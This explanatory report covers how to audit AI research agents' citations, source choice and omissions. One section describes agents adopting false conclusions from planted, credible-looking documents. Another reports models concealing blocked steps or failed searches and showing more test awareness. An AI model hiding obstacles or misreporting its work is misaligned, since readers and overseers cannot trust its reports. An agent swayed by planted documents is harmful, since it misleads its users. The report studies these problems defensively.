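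Clear definitions may make legal checks more reliable. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) used separate definitions for whether a legal source existed, whether the report represented it accurately and whether it applied to the case. A model's labels agreed closely with an expert's, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The corresponding figure for the four labels in *GANDR* was 0.275. The tests differ in other ways, so definitions may not explain the whole gap.

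### Whether cheap checkers are good enough

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The paper scored both models' verdicts on 495 claims against human labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, or 187 times as much.

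Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra passed 14.1%. But Astra also rejected about 27% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for Jev. In the example report, Jev would miss about five of the 20 bad citations and raise about 15 false alarms, while Astra would miss about three and raise about 21. Astra, the costlier model, was stricter in this test but not clearly more accurate. With only 495 claims, the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

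Price may matter little for one report. At these rates, checking the example report's 100 claims would cost half a cent with Jev and 89 cents with Astra, though long web pages would cost more than the short passages in this test. The price difference becomes important when an auditor checks thousands of reports or compares every claim with every source. The roughly 2,600 comparisons that *DeepTRACE* needed for one of GPT-5's answers would cost about 12 cents with Jev and $23 with Astra.

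Another option is to send claims to the expensive model, Astra, only when the cheaper model, Jev, has low confidence. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims at about the same balanced accuracy, but 19.2% of unsupported claims still passed. Sending Astra a random selection of claims worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was not very useful for predicting its mistakes. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

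Agreement between cheap checkers is still useful in the clearest cases. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe their company's system, which asks two cheap models first and adds a more expensive third unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. On a benchmark of 29,320 claims, the two cheap models were both confident about 5,911, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The benchmark contains many supported claims, which makes a high figure easier to reach. The third model still had to read the other 80% of claims.

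The full system had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Each cheap model alone caught about 67% of unsupported claims. The system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, so it raised fewer false alarms than the expensive model alone but also caught fewer bad citations.

Cheap models may do worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. In *RefVerifier* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano judged 59% to 65% of 100 citations correctly when the researchers gave it the relevant passages, but only 54% to 58% when the software had to find them. The larger GPT-5.6 Terra beat the small models at every level of reasoning effort, but cost more. A benchmark that supplies a short passage with each claim doesn't test how well a checker finds evidence.

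A cheap checker is probably good enough to estimate an agent's unsupported-citation rate if someone has measured the checker's errors on a random sample of that agent's citations. Reviewers can also use it to find suspicious claims. But no checker in these tests, cheap or expensive, is accurate enough for a reader to treat a claim that passes as verified when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the council's decision depends on the 2 °C figure, someone should open the Port Alder report and read the table, including its heading.

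## Judging whether the agent chose suitable sources

The four-year payback time in the council's report would pass a support check, because BrightCoat's guide gives that figure. But BrightCoat sells roof paint, which makes it an unsuitable source for the claim, and a support check cannot detect that. In one large study, about a fifth of all citations had an unsuitable source and no other fault, so they would also have passed a support check.

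### Why suitability depends on the question

For a child's dose of medicine, the agent should cite the official product information or a national health agency, because a mistake could cause serious harm and a parent may not notice it in time. A personal blog is a poor source for the dose but a reasonable one for a pancake recipe, where a mistake does little harm and the cook will soon notice it.

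Whether a source is suitable also depends on the claim. BrightCoat's guide is the best source for the price of BrightCoat's paint, but a weak one for how quickly the paint pays for itself. An auditor should therefore judge each source against the claim the agent cites it for, instead of keeping a list of good and bad websites.

Seo and colleagues turned part of this idea into a scoring table. They sorted web pages into ten subjects and six types of source, and scored each combination from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as unsuitable. Four of the ten subjects appear below.

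| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score 5 for code, because programmers test and correct each other's answers on sites such as Stack Overflow, but 1 for medicine, where anonymous contributors have no clinical accountability. For each subject, ten people, most of them specialists, independently rated the combinations of source type and subject. Their consensus was always less than two points from the score in the table.

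### A procedure for judging a source

A table like this is a quick first filter. For a claim that could change the reader's decision, an auditor can ask five questions about the source:

1. What type of source is it? The auditor should find out who published the page and whether anyone else checked it, as an editor, a peer reviewer or a regulator would.
2. What is its purpose? A page that exists to sell something may contain accurate facts but select the favorable ones.
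3. How close is it to the original evidence? If a newspaper describes the Port Alder trial, the agent should cite the trial report, because each retelling can drop a detail such as "top floor".
4. How old is the evidence? A page updated last week may still repeat a paint price from 2019, so the date of the evidence matters more than the date of the page.
5. Is it independent of the report's other sources? If three articles all take the four-year figure from BrightCoat, the report has one source for it, not three.

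BrightCoat's guide does badly on these questions. The company published it to sell paint. If the guide also gives no source or date for the four-year figure, the auditor could look for an estimate from someone with nothing to sell, or calculate one from the electricity saving in the trial and a local painter's quote. If neither is possible, the report can keep the figure and attribute it: "BrightCoat, which sells the paint, estimates four years."

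The procedure evaluates sources one at a time. Even if each one is suitable, the conclusion can still be biased if the agent left out others.

### The CITETRACE study

The scoring table comes from CITETRACE, the May 2026 dataset in which Seo and colleagues also measured support. Its 11,200 questions come from 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. The researchers chose subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement, where good answers need expertise and companies have an interest in what people believe.

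The researchers sent every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They requested an accurate, comprehensive answer and stated no preference about sources. The models wrote single answers rather than long research reports, but they chose sources from the same web that research agents use.

The researchers could evaluate 761,495 of the about 1.27 million pairs of claims and citations in the 112,000 answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels for three scores. The first compares the page's purpose with the kind of question, so a promotional page cited for a simple fact scores 1. The second is suitability, from the table above. The third is fidelity, the researchers' term for support.

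They found that 30.6% of citations failed on support, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. In about four-fifths of the citations that failed on support, the judge found nothing in the page that supported the claim, though the paper describes this whole group as distorting their sources. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, companies 21.1%, official bodies 17.5% and research papers 8.8%.

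When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately repeated a sentence from a fitness app's blog about dizziness and bruising. The citation got full marks for support but the lowest score for suitability.

Unsuitable sources were more common on pages about medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than on other pages (21.1%). Part of this gap comes from the scoring table. No page about everyday life, shopping or social matters can score below 3, so about a fifth of the citations could not be rated unsuitable.

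### The trade-off between support and suitability

Models that represented their sources accurately tended to choose less suitable ones. The table lists the ten models in order of support.

| Model | Citation lacks support | Source is unsuitable | Official sources | Blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
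| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

Some models choose more suitable sources than others, mainly because they cite official bodies more often instead of blogs. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official sources, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 12%.

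The trade-off depends heavily on four models from OpenAI and xAI. Among the first six models in the table, the unsupported-citation rate ranges from 12% to 34%, while the share of unsuitable sources stays between 30% and 33.5%. Results for Perplexity's two models also suggest that a model can support its claims better without choosing much worse sources. Sonar Reasoning Pro had about half the unsupported-citation rate of Sonar, and its share of unsuitable sources was only 1.5 percentage points higher.

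Some of the trade-off may also come from how faithfulness is measured. GPT-5, for example, lost marks for the Covid-19 survival rate it had correctly calculated from official figures. If official pages often contain raw figures, models that cite those pages will look less faithful than they are.

### Whether the search system matters more than the model

Models from the same company usually chose similar sources. Seo and colleagues conclude that source selection depends more on the company's search system than on the model, and report that the company accounts for 96% of the variance in the sources' suitability.

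The company accounts for that 96% of the variation between models, but for only about 4% of all variation in the suitability scores. Total variation, measured as the sum of squared differences from the average, was about 1.13 million. Differences between models made up 46,193 of this, with 44,370 from differences between companies and 1,823 from differences between models from the same company. Most of the rest is between citations by the same model, whose sources vary from one question to the next. The company can still matter a great deal in practice, since the share of unsuitable sources was 11.7% for OpenAI and over 30% for Anthropic, Google and Perplexity.

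The 96% also doesn't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model, because two models from one company usually share much of their training as well as their search tool. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause with their data. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used the same search tool, yet GPT-5 mini cited unsuitable sources almost twice as often.

Comparisons that change only one component are more informative. Claims from Perplexity's reasoning model were much better supported than those from its ordinary model, but the two models chose similar types of source. This suggests that reasoning improves a model's use of sources more than its choice of them. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired DeepSeek models with search tools of different quality. A model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did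 with a worse one.

Knowing which company made an agent gives only a rough idea of which sources it will find, because even one company's products can draw on different parts of the web. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that the domains (website addresses such as nih.gov) cited by Google Search, Google's AI Mode and Gemini differed by at least 30%.

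The evidence favors improving search before paying for a larger model from the same company. A user who needs better sources can start by limiting the agent's search to suitable websites, if the product allows it.

### Weak points in the CITETRACE figures

The scoring table uses the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question. A blog about herbal tea, filed under everyday life, would score 4 even if a model cited it for a drug dose. The method therefore misses some mismatches it was designed to find.

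The company's page would probably also pass BrightCoat's guide, where a company page on a technical or everyday subject scores 3. The council wants help with a decision, and the guide deliberately scores promotional pages 3 as well for questions that compare options. The table cannot reflect that this company gains from this claim.

The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, so the true share of unsuitable sources could be higher or lower than they measured. Retrieval failed most often on forums (68%) and on blogs and social media (55%), and the researchers argue that the failure rates they report for agents are therefore minimums. Including a missing medical forum would have raised the share of unsuitable sources. But the share would have fallen if they had included a programming forum or many of the missing PDFs, which were often official reports or research papers.

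One small model, GPT-4o mini, assigned all the labels. It agreed well with people on 200 examples for each type of label, scoring between 0.79 and 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it may tend to mislabel corporate blogs. In two of the paper's examples, it labeled the fitness app's blog and a probiotics seller's blog as the work of individuals, although the instructions put corporate blogs under companies. Both pages fail either way because they are about medicine, but in finance, education, code and technology, the same mistake would turn a passing score of 3 into a failing 2.

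The paper also gives two figures for how many users see a misleading citation, "up to 96%" and "up to 90%". The first matches the highest rate in its detailed results, but those results don't show a maximum of 90%. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had the highest rate, with 96.1% of its answers containing at least one citation that failed on support, suitability or purpose. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 71.3%.

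Both figures measure answers rather than users. They cover only questions that the researchers submitted, and they leave out answers with no citation that could be evaluated. They also rise with the number of citations per answer. Only 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations lacked support, but its answers averaged 12.7 evaluated citations, so 63% of the answers contained at least one unsupported citation.

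### Other audits of cited sources

*SourceBench* judges pages by more than their type, using eight criteria that include relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness, the author's expertise and how clearly the page is laid out. Jin and colleagues scored 3,996 sources from 12 systems on 100 questions, ranging from shopping to fact-checking. GPT-5 ranked first overall and on six of the eight criteria, which fits its low rate of unsuitable sources in CITETRACE.

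The ranking below GPT-5 is less certain. The researchers used the same 45 pages, graded by two graduate students, to tune the automated judge and to measure its accuracy, so it may do worse on new pages. Even on those pages, its average error for freshness was 0.91 points out of 5. Gensee, a search tool from a company that employs one of the researchers, ranked third mainly because of its relevance scores, despite lower scores for authority. Averaging the criteria lets high relevance offset a doubtful publisher, which may be acceptable for shopping advice but not for a drug dose.

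In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared the sources in Google's AI summaries with the ordinary results on the same page. They searched for trending topics over 40 days in the spring of 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. Each website received a credibility score from 0 to 1, which combined several sets of expert and public ratings. Sources in the summaries averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all ordinary results on the first page.

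That comparison includes results far down the page that few people would click. The top result for each search scored 0.777, compared with 0.740 for Google's summaries, and the top three results also scored slightly higher than the summaries. The summaries are therefore more selective than the first page as a whole, but their sources are not better than those a reader would probably open first. About 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page, and these scored slightly higher than the other cited domains.

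Xu and colleagues also found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, and that this lack of support was largely unrelated to the quality of the sources. An auditor therefore can't infer from good sources that the claims are supported, or from supported claims that the sources are good.

Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. They found that 37% of the domains in the results appeared only in the AI engines. But the AI engines' sources were no more credible overall, so a wider range of websites doesn't by itself mean better evidence.

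### AI-generated pages among the sources

An agent may also cite pages that another AI system wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they tested. The rates ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.

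Pangram flagged none of 200 texts that people had written before 2022. It missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had linked to AI-generated content, assuming all of them were AI-generated. The researchers therefore treat 16% as a minimum. That is reasonable if Pangram also rarely flags recent human writing, but the test on older texts cannot confirm that it does, especially for people who used AI to polish their own work.

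An AI-generated page may be correct, but an auditor's main difficulty is tracing its evidence, since the page may simply reword others. One website with 28 flagged pages calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". An agent that cites this website is relying on another system's summary and should instead cite the sources behind it. If the agent cites both the summary and one of those sources, the claim appears to have two independent sources but has only one.

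### Where domain ratings mislead

Software can look up ratings of whole websites instantly, but many suitable sources have no rating. In the study of Google's summaries, 40% of the cited links had no score. Unrated websites included nfl.com, an obvious place to look up the date of an American football draft. Zhang and colleagues used credibility ratings that cover only news sites, so the ratings are little help in judging sources on medicine or engineering.

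The result can also depend on the choice of rating. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with three other ratings. The summaries still scored higher on two, but both of those ratings come from data also used in the original score. The third, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

When the researchers kept only websites that this third rating also covered, the gap on the original score shrank from 0.12 to 0.005, so much of the summaries' apparent advantage may come from which websites have a rating. Xu and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Sinan Aral and two coauthors, which used broad categories of credibility and found that Google's summaries cited less credible sources than ordinary search did.

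A single domain can contain very different pages. In the ratings used by Xu and colleagues, facebook.com scores 0.407, while its news section scores 0.833. Allaham and Diakopoulos found flagged pages on the US National Institutes of Health domain, nih.gov, mostly in PubMed Central. They count PubMed Central as a government source, but it archives papers by outside researchers. A reader can tell from the government address who stores a paper, but not who wrote it or whether its methods are sound.

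A low rating can be equally misleading. A company's website may be the only original source for its prices, and a forum post by the engineer who fixed a software bug may be better evidence than a news article about it. Domain ratings help the auditor choose which sources to examine first, but the auditor still has to read the page and consider the claim.

### How agents respond to credible-looking false documents

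A source can also look suitable in every visible way and still be false. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested this by adding invented documents to the material that research agents could retrieve. For each of 100 research tasks, a model wrote a false conclusion, and the researchers checked by hand that it was false. The model then wrote supporting documents in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and posts, attributing them to institutions of varying authority. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained.

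The researchers tested two open-source agents, each with three different models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a single false document was present, compared with none when there wasn't one. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it.

This figure measures how agents respond after they encounter a convincing falsehood, not how often they encounter one. The researchers made sure the false documents were available and, by default, formatted them as papers from a prestigious institution. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of ordinary reports contain such errors.

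The adoption rate hardly depended on where false documents appeared in the search results (66.2% at the top, 64.5% at the bottom). Adding more false documents did not consistently raise the rate either, so one was often enough. Timing mattered more. The rate was 40.5% when the document was present from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during research, and much higher when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An auditor with the agent's work records could therefore start with important sources that the agent added late.

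The agents failed even though their models could recognize the documents as false. The experiment used only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading beforehand, and three of those models also powered the open-source agents. These three rejected the documents when asked about them directly, but often based their conclusions on the same kind of document when they came across it during a long research task.

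The researchers tried two defenses. The first instructed the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence confirmed it, and to base important claims on primary sources or independent, reliable ones. The second added another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Each defense made the research agent less likely to adopt false conclusions, but even together they did not prevent this. The checking agent searched the same material as the research agent, including the false documents, so it could mistake the original falsehood for confirmation.

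People with something to gain may also plant misleading pages for agents to find, and an impressive name on a document is easy to fake. If the council's decision depended on a single university study, the auditor should confirm on the university's own website that the study exists, then look for independently collected evidence.

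## Finding what the report leaves out

Every check described so far starts with a reference, a claim or a cited page from the report. When the report leaves out evidence, as the council's report left out the heating study, a checker has nothing to start with.

*DealsFlow* (2026) describes an AI system that helps venture capital investors decide which deals deserve a closer look. Two reviewers rated the 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found that 84.2% had full support and 93.3% had at least partial support. They also found nine material issues that the reports omitted. These omissions did not affect the 84.2% figure, which covers only claims the system made. The reviewers did not rate how serious the issues were.

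A higher support rate can come with more omissions, as happened when Chaganti used software to correct finished reports. An agent could reach a 100% support rate by accurately reporting only one side of a question, and *DeepTRACE* found one-sided answers to its debate questions.

### Three kinds of omission

An omission is silent if the report doesn't tell the reader about it. The table shows three kinds, with examples from the council's report.

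| What is missing | How it could happen | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never searched for | The agent searches for "white roofs cooling" and never for heating costs | Only in sources outside the agent's work |
| Evidence the agent read but did not report | The agent opens the heating study and leaves it out | The list of pages it opened, or its notes |
| A failure in the agent's own work | The page with current electricity prices does not load, so the agent uses an old price without saying so | The error message from the failed request |

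Someone who has only the report can't tell these causes apart. The nine issues in the *DealsFlow* reports could belong to any of the three rows. The cause matters to a developer, because a better writing model won't help an agent that never ran the right search.

### How early finds steer a search

An agent bases each new search partly on what it has already found, which is often useful. In an example from *PANINI-DR* (2026), an agent used biographical clues to identify a man as Jim Bridger, then searched for his name to find the expedition he had joined. A rival agent, SLEUTH, never identified Bridger, so it couldn't search for his name. On one benchmark, SLEUTH reached fewer than half of the pages marked in advance as sources, while PANINI-DR reached most of them.

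The same dependence can make a search one-sided. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early document that supports a claim can lead the agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The report may accurately describe everything the agent read and still reach a conclusion that the wider evidence doesn't support.

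To measure this, the researchers choose a set of documents, called the candidate pool, before the search begins. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 that shows which side of the question it supports. The researchers then compare the average score of the documents the agent read with the average for the whole pool.

One experiment used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. The researchers replaced its search tool with a fixed set of documents from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of debatable claims with evidence for and against each one. They ran the agent in pairs of runs that began with the same query, ranking supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other.

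By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 64% of the pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%. After two searches, the average score of the documents it had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, on a scale that spans 2 points, even though both rankings drew on the same pool of documents.

The experiment used deliberately lopsided rankings and an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. An ordinary search engine would usually mix the two sides more, and a newer model might look harder for counterevidence. The experiment shows that the order of search results can change what an agent reads, but it doesn't measure how often this distorts real reports.

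### Estimating what the whole pool shows

Xiao and colleagues also propose Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which estimates the pool's average from the few documents an agent reads. It starts with a score predicted for every document before the search. When the agent reads a document, CESS compares the actual score with the prediction and gives the error more weight if the agent was unlikely to choose that document.

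Without its final adjustment, the method can be written as:

estimate = average prediction + average over rounds of (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

Here *N* is the number of documents in the pool, *p* is the probability that the agent would choose this document in this round, and *s* is the probability that it would not stop before this round.

Suppose a pool contains ten invented studies on whether white roofs save schools money over a year. The predictions average 0.10, and a positive score means the roofs save money. The agent reads two studies and cannot stop early, so *s* is 1.

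| Study | Probability of choice | Predicted score | Actual score | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| B | 5% | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 2 | −0.80 |

If the agent chose at random, each study would have a 10% chance of being chosen. Study A was four times as likely as that to be chosen, so its error gets a weight of 1/4. Study B was half as likely, so its error gets a weight of 2, because it also represents other studies that the agent tends to avoid. The weighted errors average −0.375, and the estimate is 0.10 − 0.375 = −0.275. A plain average of the two studies would be +0.2, which has the opposite sign.

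One unlikely document reversed the result here. Such swings are a serious problem in short searches, so CESS keeps only part of the correction. Keeping half would give 0.10 − 0.1875, or about −0.09.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the full correction gives the right pool average over many searches, even if the predictions are poor. The proof requires accurate records of the probabilities, and every document must have some chance of being chosen. It does not cover the partial correction that CESS uses in practice, so the case for that version depends on experiments.

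### How well the correction works

The main experiment used 200 questions from MS2, a dataset of medical studies drawn from systematic reviews. The pools contained 3,169 studies, or about 16 per question, and each search made four selections. Two open models wrote the queries.

The plain average of the studies read differed from the pool's average by 0.174, while the CESS estimate differed by 0.158, or 9.2% less. Switching between the supporting-first and opposing-first rankings changed the plain average by 0.245 and the CESS estimate by 0.148, or 39.4% less. The full correction did worse than the plain average on both measures, so these improvements depended on applying only part of it.

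The gains look much larger in the experiment with the public agent, which covered 36 claims and 216 runs. The table shows the results after two searches. An estimate had the wrong direction if its category (positive, negative or neutral) differed from that of the pool's average.

| Estimate | Average error | Change between rankings | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 49.1% |
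| Prediction made before the search | 0.240 | 0 | 33.3% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 31.0% |

Compared with the plain average, CESS cut the error by 60.1% and the effect of ranking by 87.2%. But the prediction alone cut the error by 58% before the agent had read anything, so most of the gain in accuracy in this experiment came from having a good prediction for the whole pool, and only a little from correcting for the agent's choices. CESS still got the direction wrong in almost a third of runs.

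A simpler method had a lower error than CESS in another test, which used searches of up to ten rounds on 36 questions. CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.411 for the plain average. Giving every question the same answer, the average from 267 other questions, produced an error of 0.279, and mixing that answer with the average of the documents read reduced the error to 0.243. CESS started from a poor prediction in this test, which probably explains part of its weak result.

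Any method can look stable if it stays close to a fixed guess, so the researchers also compared CESS with a simple alternative at equal accuracy. CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. The recorded probabilities seem to help in some settings, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

CESS cannot show how far an agent's choices distorted its search, because a perfect correction would give the same estimate whether the agent found supporting or opposing documents first. Measuring the distortion requires changing the agent's behavior and running it again.

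Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions. In some runs they replaced the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, and in some they made it continue for ten rounds instead of stopping when it chose to, after about five. The effect of the agent's document choices was moderately consistent across repeated runs (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect consistency), but the effect of its stopping decisions was not (about 0.10). Running the same agent on the same question again may therefore reproduce some of the original slant.

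### When part of the pool is out of reach

A search tool that shows only its top results may give some documents no chance of being chosen. No weighting can make up for those, so Xiao and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose 20% of the pool is out of reach and the other 80% has an average score of 0.5. The pool's average is lowest if every unreachable document scores −1, and highest if every one scores 1:

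- Lowest: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2
- Highest: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

The whole pool therefore still supports the claim, though perhaps less strongly than the reachable part does. If half the pool were out of reach, the overall average could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.75, so the missing documents could reverse the conclusion. With a reachable average of 0.5, a reversal becomes possible once more than a third of the pool is out of reach.

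The range is reliable but may be too wide to use. In one simulation, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but it was typically about 1.9 wide on a scale that spans 2.

### Why readers cannot apply the method

Nobody has a complete list of the documents relevant to a report based on the open web, so nobody can say what share of them the agent could reach. CESS also needs the probability of each choice the agent made, which a history of opened pages doesn't include. Xiao and colleagues had these probabilities because they controlled the search tool.

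Even a perfect estimate would describe only the chosen pool of documents. The researchers give every document equal weight, so ten weak studies can outweigh one strong one, although the method allows other weights. Their medical scores also record only whether an outcome rose or fell, not by how much. A developer could use CESS to compare versions of an agent before release, but a reader needs a simpler method.

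### Evidence the agent read but did not report

An agent can find good evidence and then leave it out of its report. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of practical research tasks, gives credit for evidence only if it appears in the final report. Across 12 systems, those that took more search steps tended to score higher (rank correlation of 0.76), as did those that wrote longer reports (correlation of 0.60).

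A long report can still lack the facts its reader needs. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote about 12,100 characters per report and scored 43.1%, while Hy4 Preview wrote about 10,000 and scored 49.7%. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote slightly more than Hy4 Preview but scored only 34.7%. These scores don't distinguish facts the agents never found from facts they found but left out.

Comparing the sources an agent read with those in its report shows which ones it left out. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, asked OpenAI's and Google's agents to survey research on language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. Both agents examined many relevant sources, but Google's often did not mention the ones it had found. The researchers produced only a few reports, rated them themselves and used early versions of both products, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how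 common it is now.

When several models divide the work, information may be lost before the final model starts writing. If the first summary of the heating study kept its figures for summer cooling but dropped those for winter heating, the writing model would never receive the winter figures.

An auditor who has the agent's notes can run the support check in reverse, by listing the findings in the notes and looking for each one in the report. Many will be missing for good reasons, such as repetition or irrelevance. The auditor should start with missing findings that conflict with the report's conclusion, since they are the most likely to change it. To catch findings that never reached the notes, the auditor has to compare the notes with the pages the agent read.

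An overall quality score is a poor substitute for this comparison. A judge model given only a fluent, well-cited report can't detect that the agent opened a study and ignored it. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* had the agent's work records and still often missed planted faults, some of which were omissions.

### When leaving something out is fair

A report has to leave out most of what the agent read, or it would be no easier to use than the sources. An omission misleads readers when the missing evidence would change what they conclude or how confident they are.

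*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) provides a form that helps with this judgment, written for an AI judge but usable by a person. The judge first identifies what kind of claim the report makes, because that determines what could undermine it. For example, one town where white roofs didn't save schools money would cast doubt on the claim "White roofs save schools money", which describes a general pattern. It would not disprove "White roofs can save schools money", which describes a possibility.

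The judge next states what the evidence as a whole establishes and what the qualifying evidence changes. Finally, the judge chooses a repair on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (replace the claim). The scores below are illustrative, and the evidence is again invented.

| Claim in the report | Evidence left out | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| White roofs keep top-floor classrooms cooler in summer. | Another trial with the same result | 1: none |
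| White roofs cut summer electricity use. | The effect shrinks if nobody washes the roof | 2: add the limitation |
| White roofs save schools money in this climate. | Heating costs rose by more than cooling costs fell | 5: replace the claim |

Leaving out the second trial is ordinary summarizing. The washing problem belongs in the report if the council has to budget for maintenance, but a one-paragraph answer for a curious resident could reasonably skip it. Any version that recommends the roofs as a way to save money must include the heating study.

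An agent can also avoid a silent omission by stating the limits of its work. If it writes "This report does not consider heating costs" in a report for the council, the gap is still serious, but the council knows to ask about those costs.

### Failures the agent does not mention

An agent may also fail to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often left out such obstacles. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

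OpenAI treats hiding a failed search as a form of deception. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one titled "Broken Search Tool". A hidden search failure is especially serious in research because readers may take the lack of results as a finding. If every search for heating costs returned an error, the sentence "no evidence of higher heating costs was found" would be true but misleading.

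OpenAI's results do not show how often research agents hide such failures, but agents have plenty of chances to do so because many sites block automated visitors. An agent that can't open a study may rely on the search snippet, cite a weaker source or drop the subject, and the finished report may look the same as if the agent had opened the study.

Test results may also understate the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test might disclose obstacles more often than it does in normal use, though this finding alone doesn't establish that.

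Before the research starts, users can ask the agent to end its report with a list of searches that failed, pages it could not open and questions it could not answer. The improvement in Codex makes this worth trying, but instructions that work for coding may work less well for research.

### What to do with only the report

A reader without access to the agent's records can still look for the most damaging omissions. The best place to start is the conclusion the decision depends on, because checking every sentence for missing evidence would take too long.

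The reader can reverse the report's main conclusion and **search for the opposite** in the words a critic would use. For the council, "white roofs raise school heating costs" is a better query than "white roofs benefits and drawbacks" because it names a specific way the conclusion could fail. Using a different search engine from the agent's also helps, since a second run of the same agent may repeat its slant.

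This search is designed to favor contrary evidence, so finding some doesn't prove the report wrong. The reader should judge whether the source is suitable and whether its evidence would change the conclusion. Finding nothing is mildly reassuring, but one search can miss a study as easily as the agent could.

**A reader can compare the report with an existing systematic review**, which explains how its authors searched and lists the studies they included. The reader can check which of those studies the report omits, then look at what they found. Azime and colleagues made a similar comparison using published surveys, and judged that the two agents they tested did poorly at identifying the more valuable research.

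The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much evidence both may have missed. Suppose the report cites 8 studies, the review includes 12, and 6 appear in both. The report includes half of the review's studies. If it also includes about half of all the relevant studies, there are about 16. Together, the report and review contain 14 different studies, which leaves about two that both missed. The number missed is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the best-known studies.

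A study's absence from the report needs an explanation but isn't always a fault, because the review that cites the study may be out of date or cover a slightly different question. The explanation needs to be stronger if five of the six missing studies found no savings.

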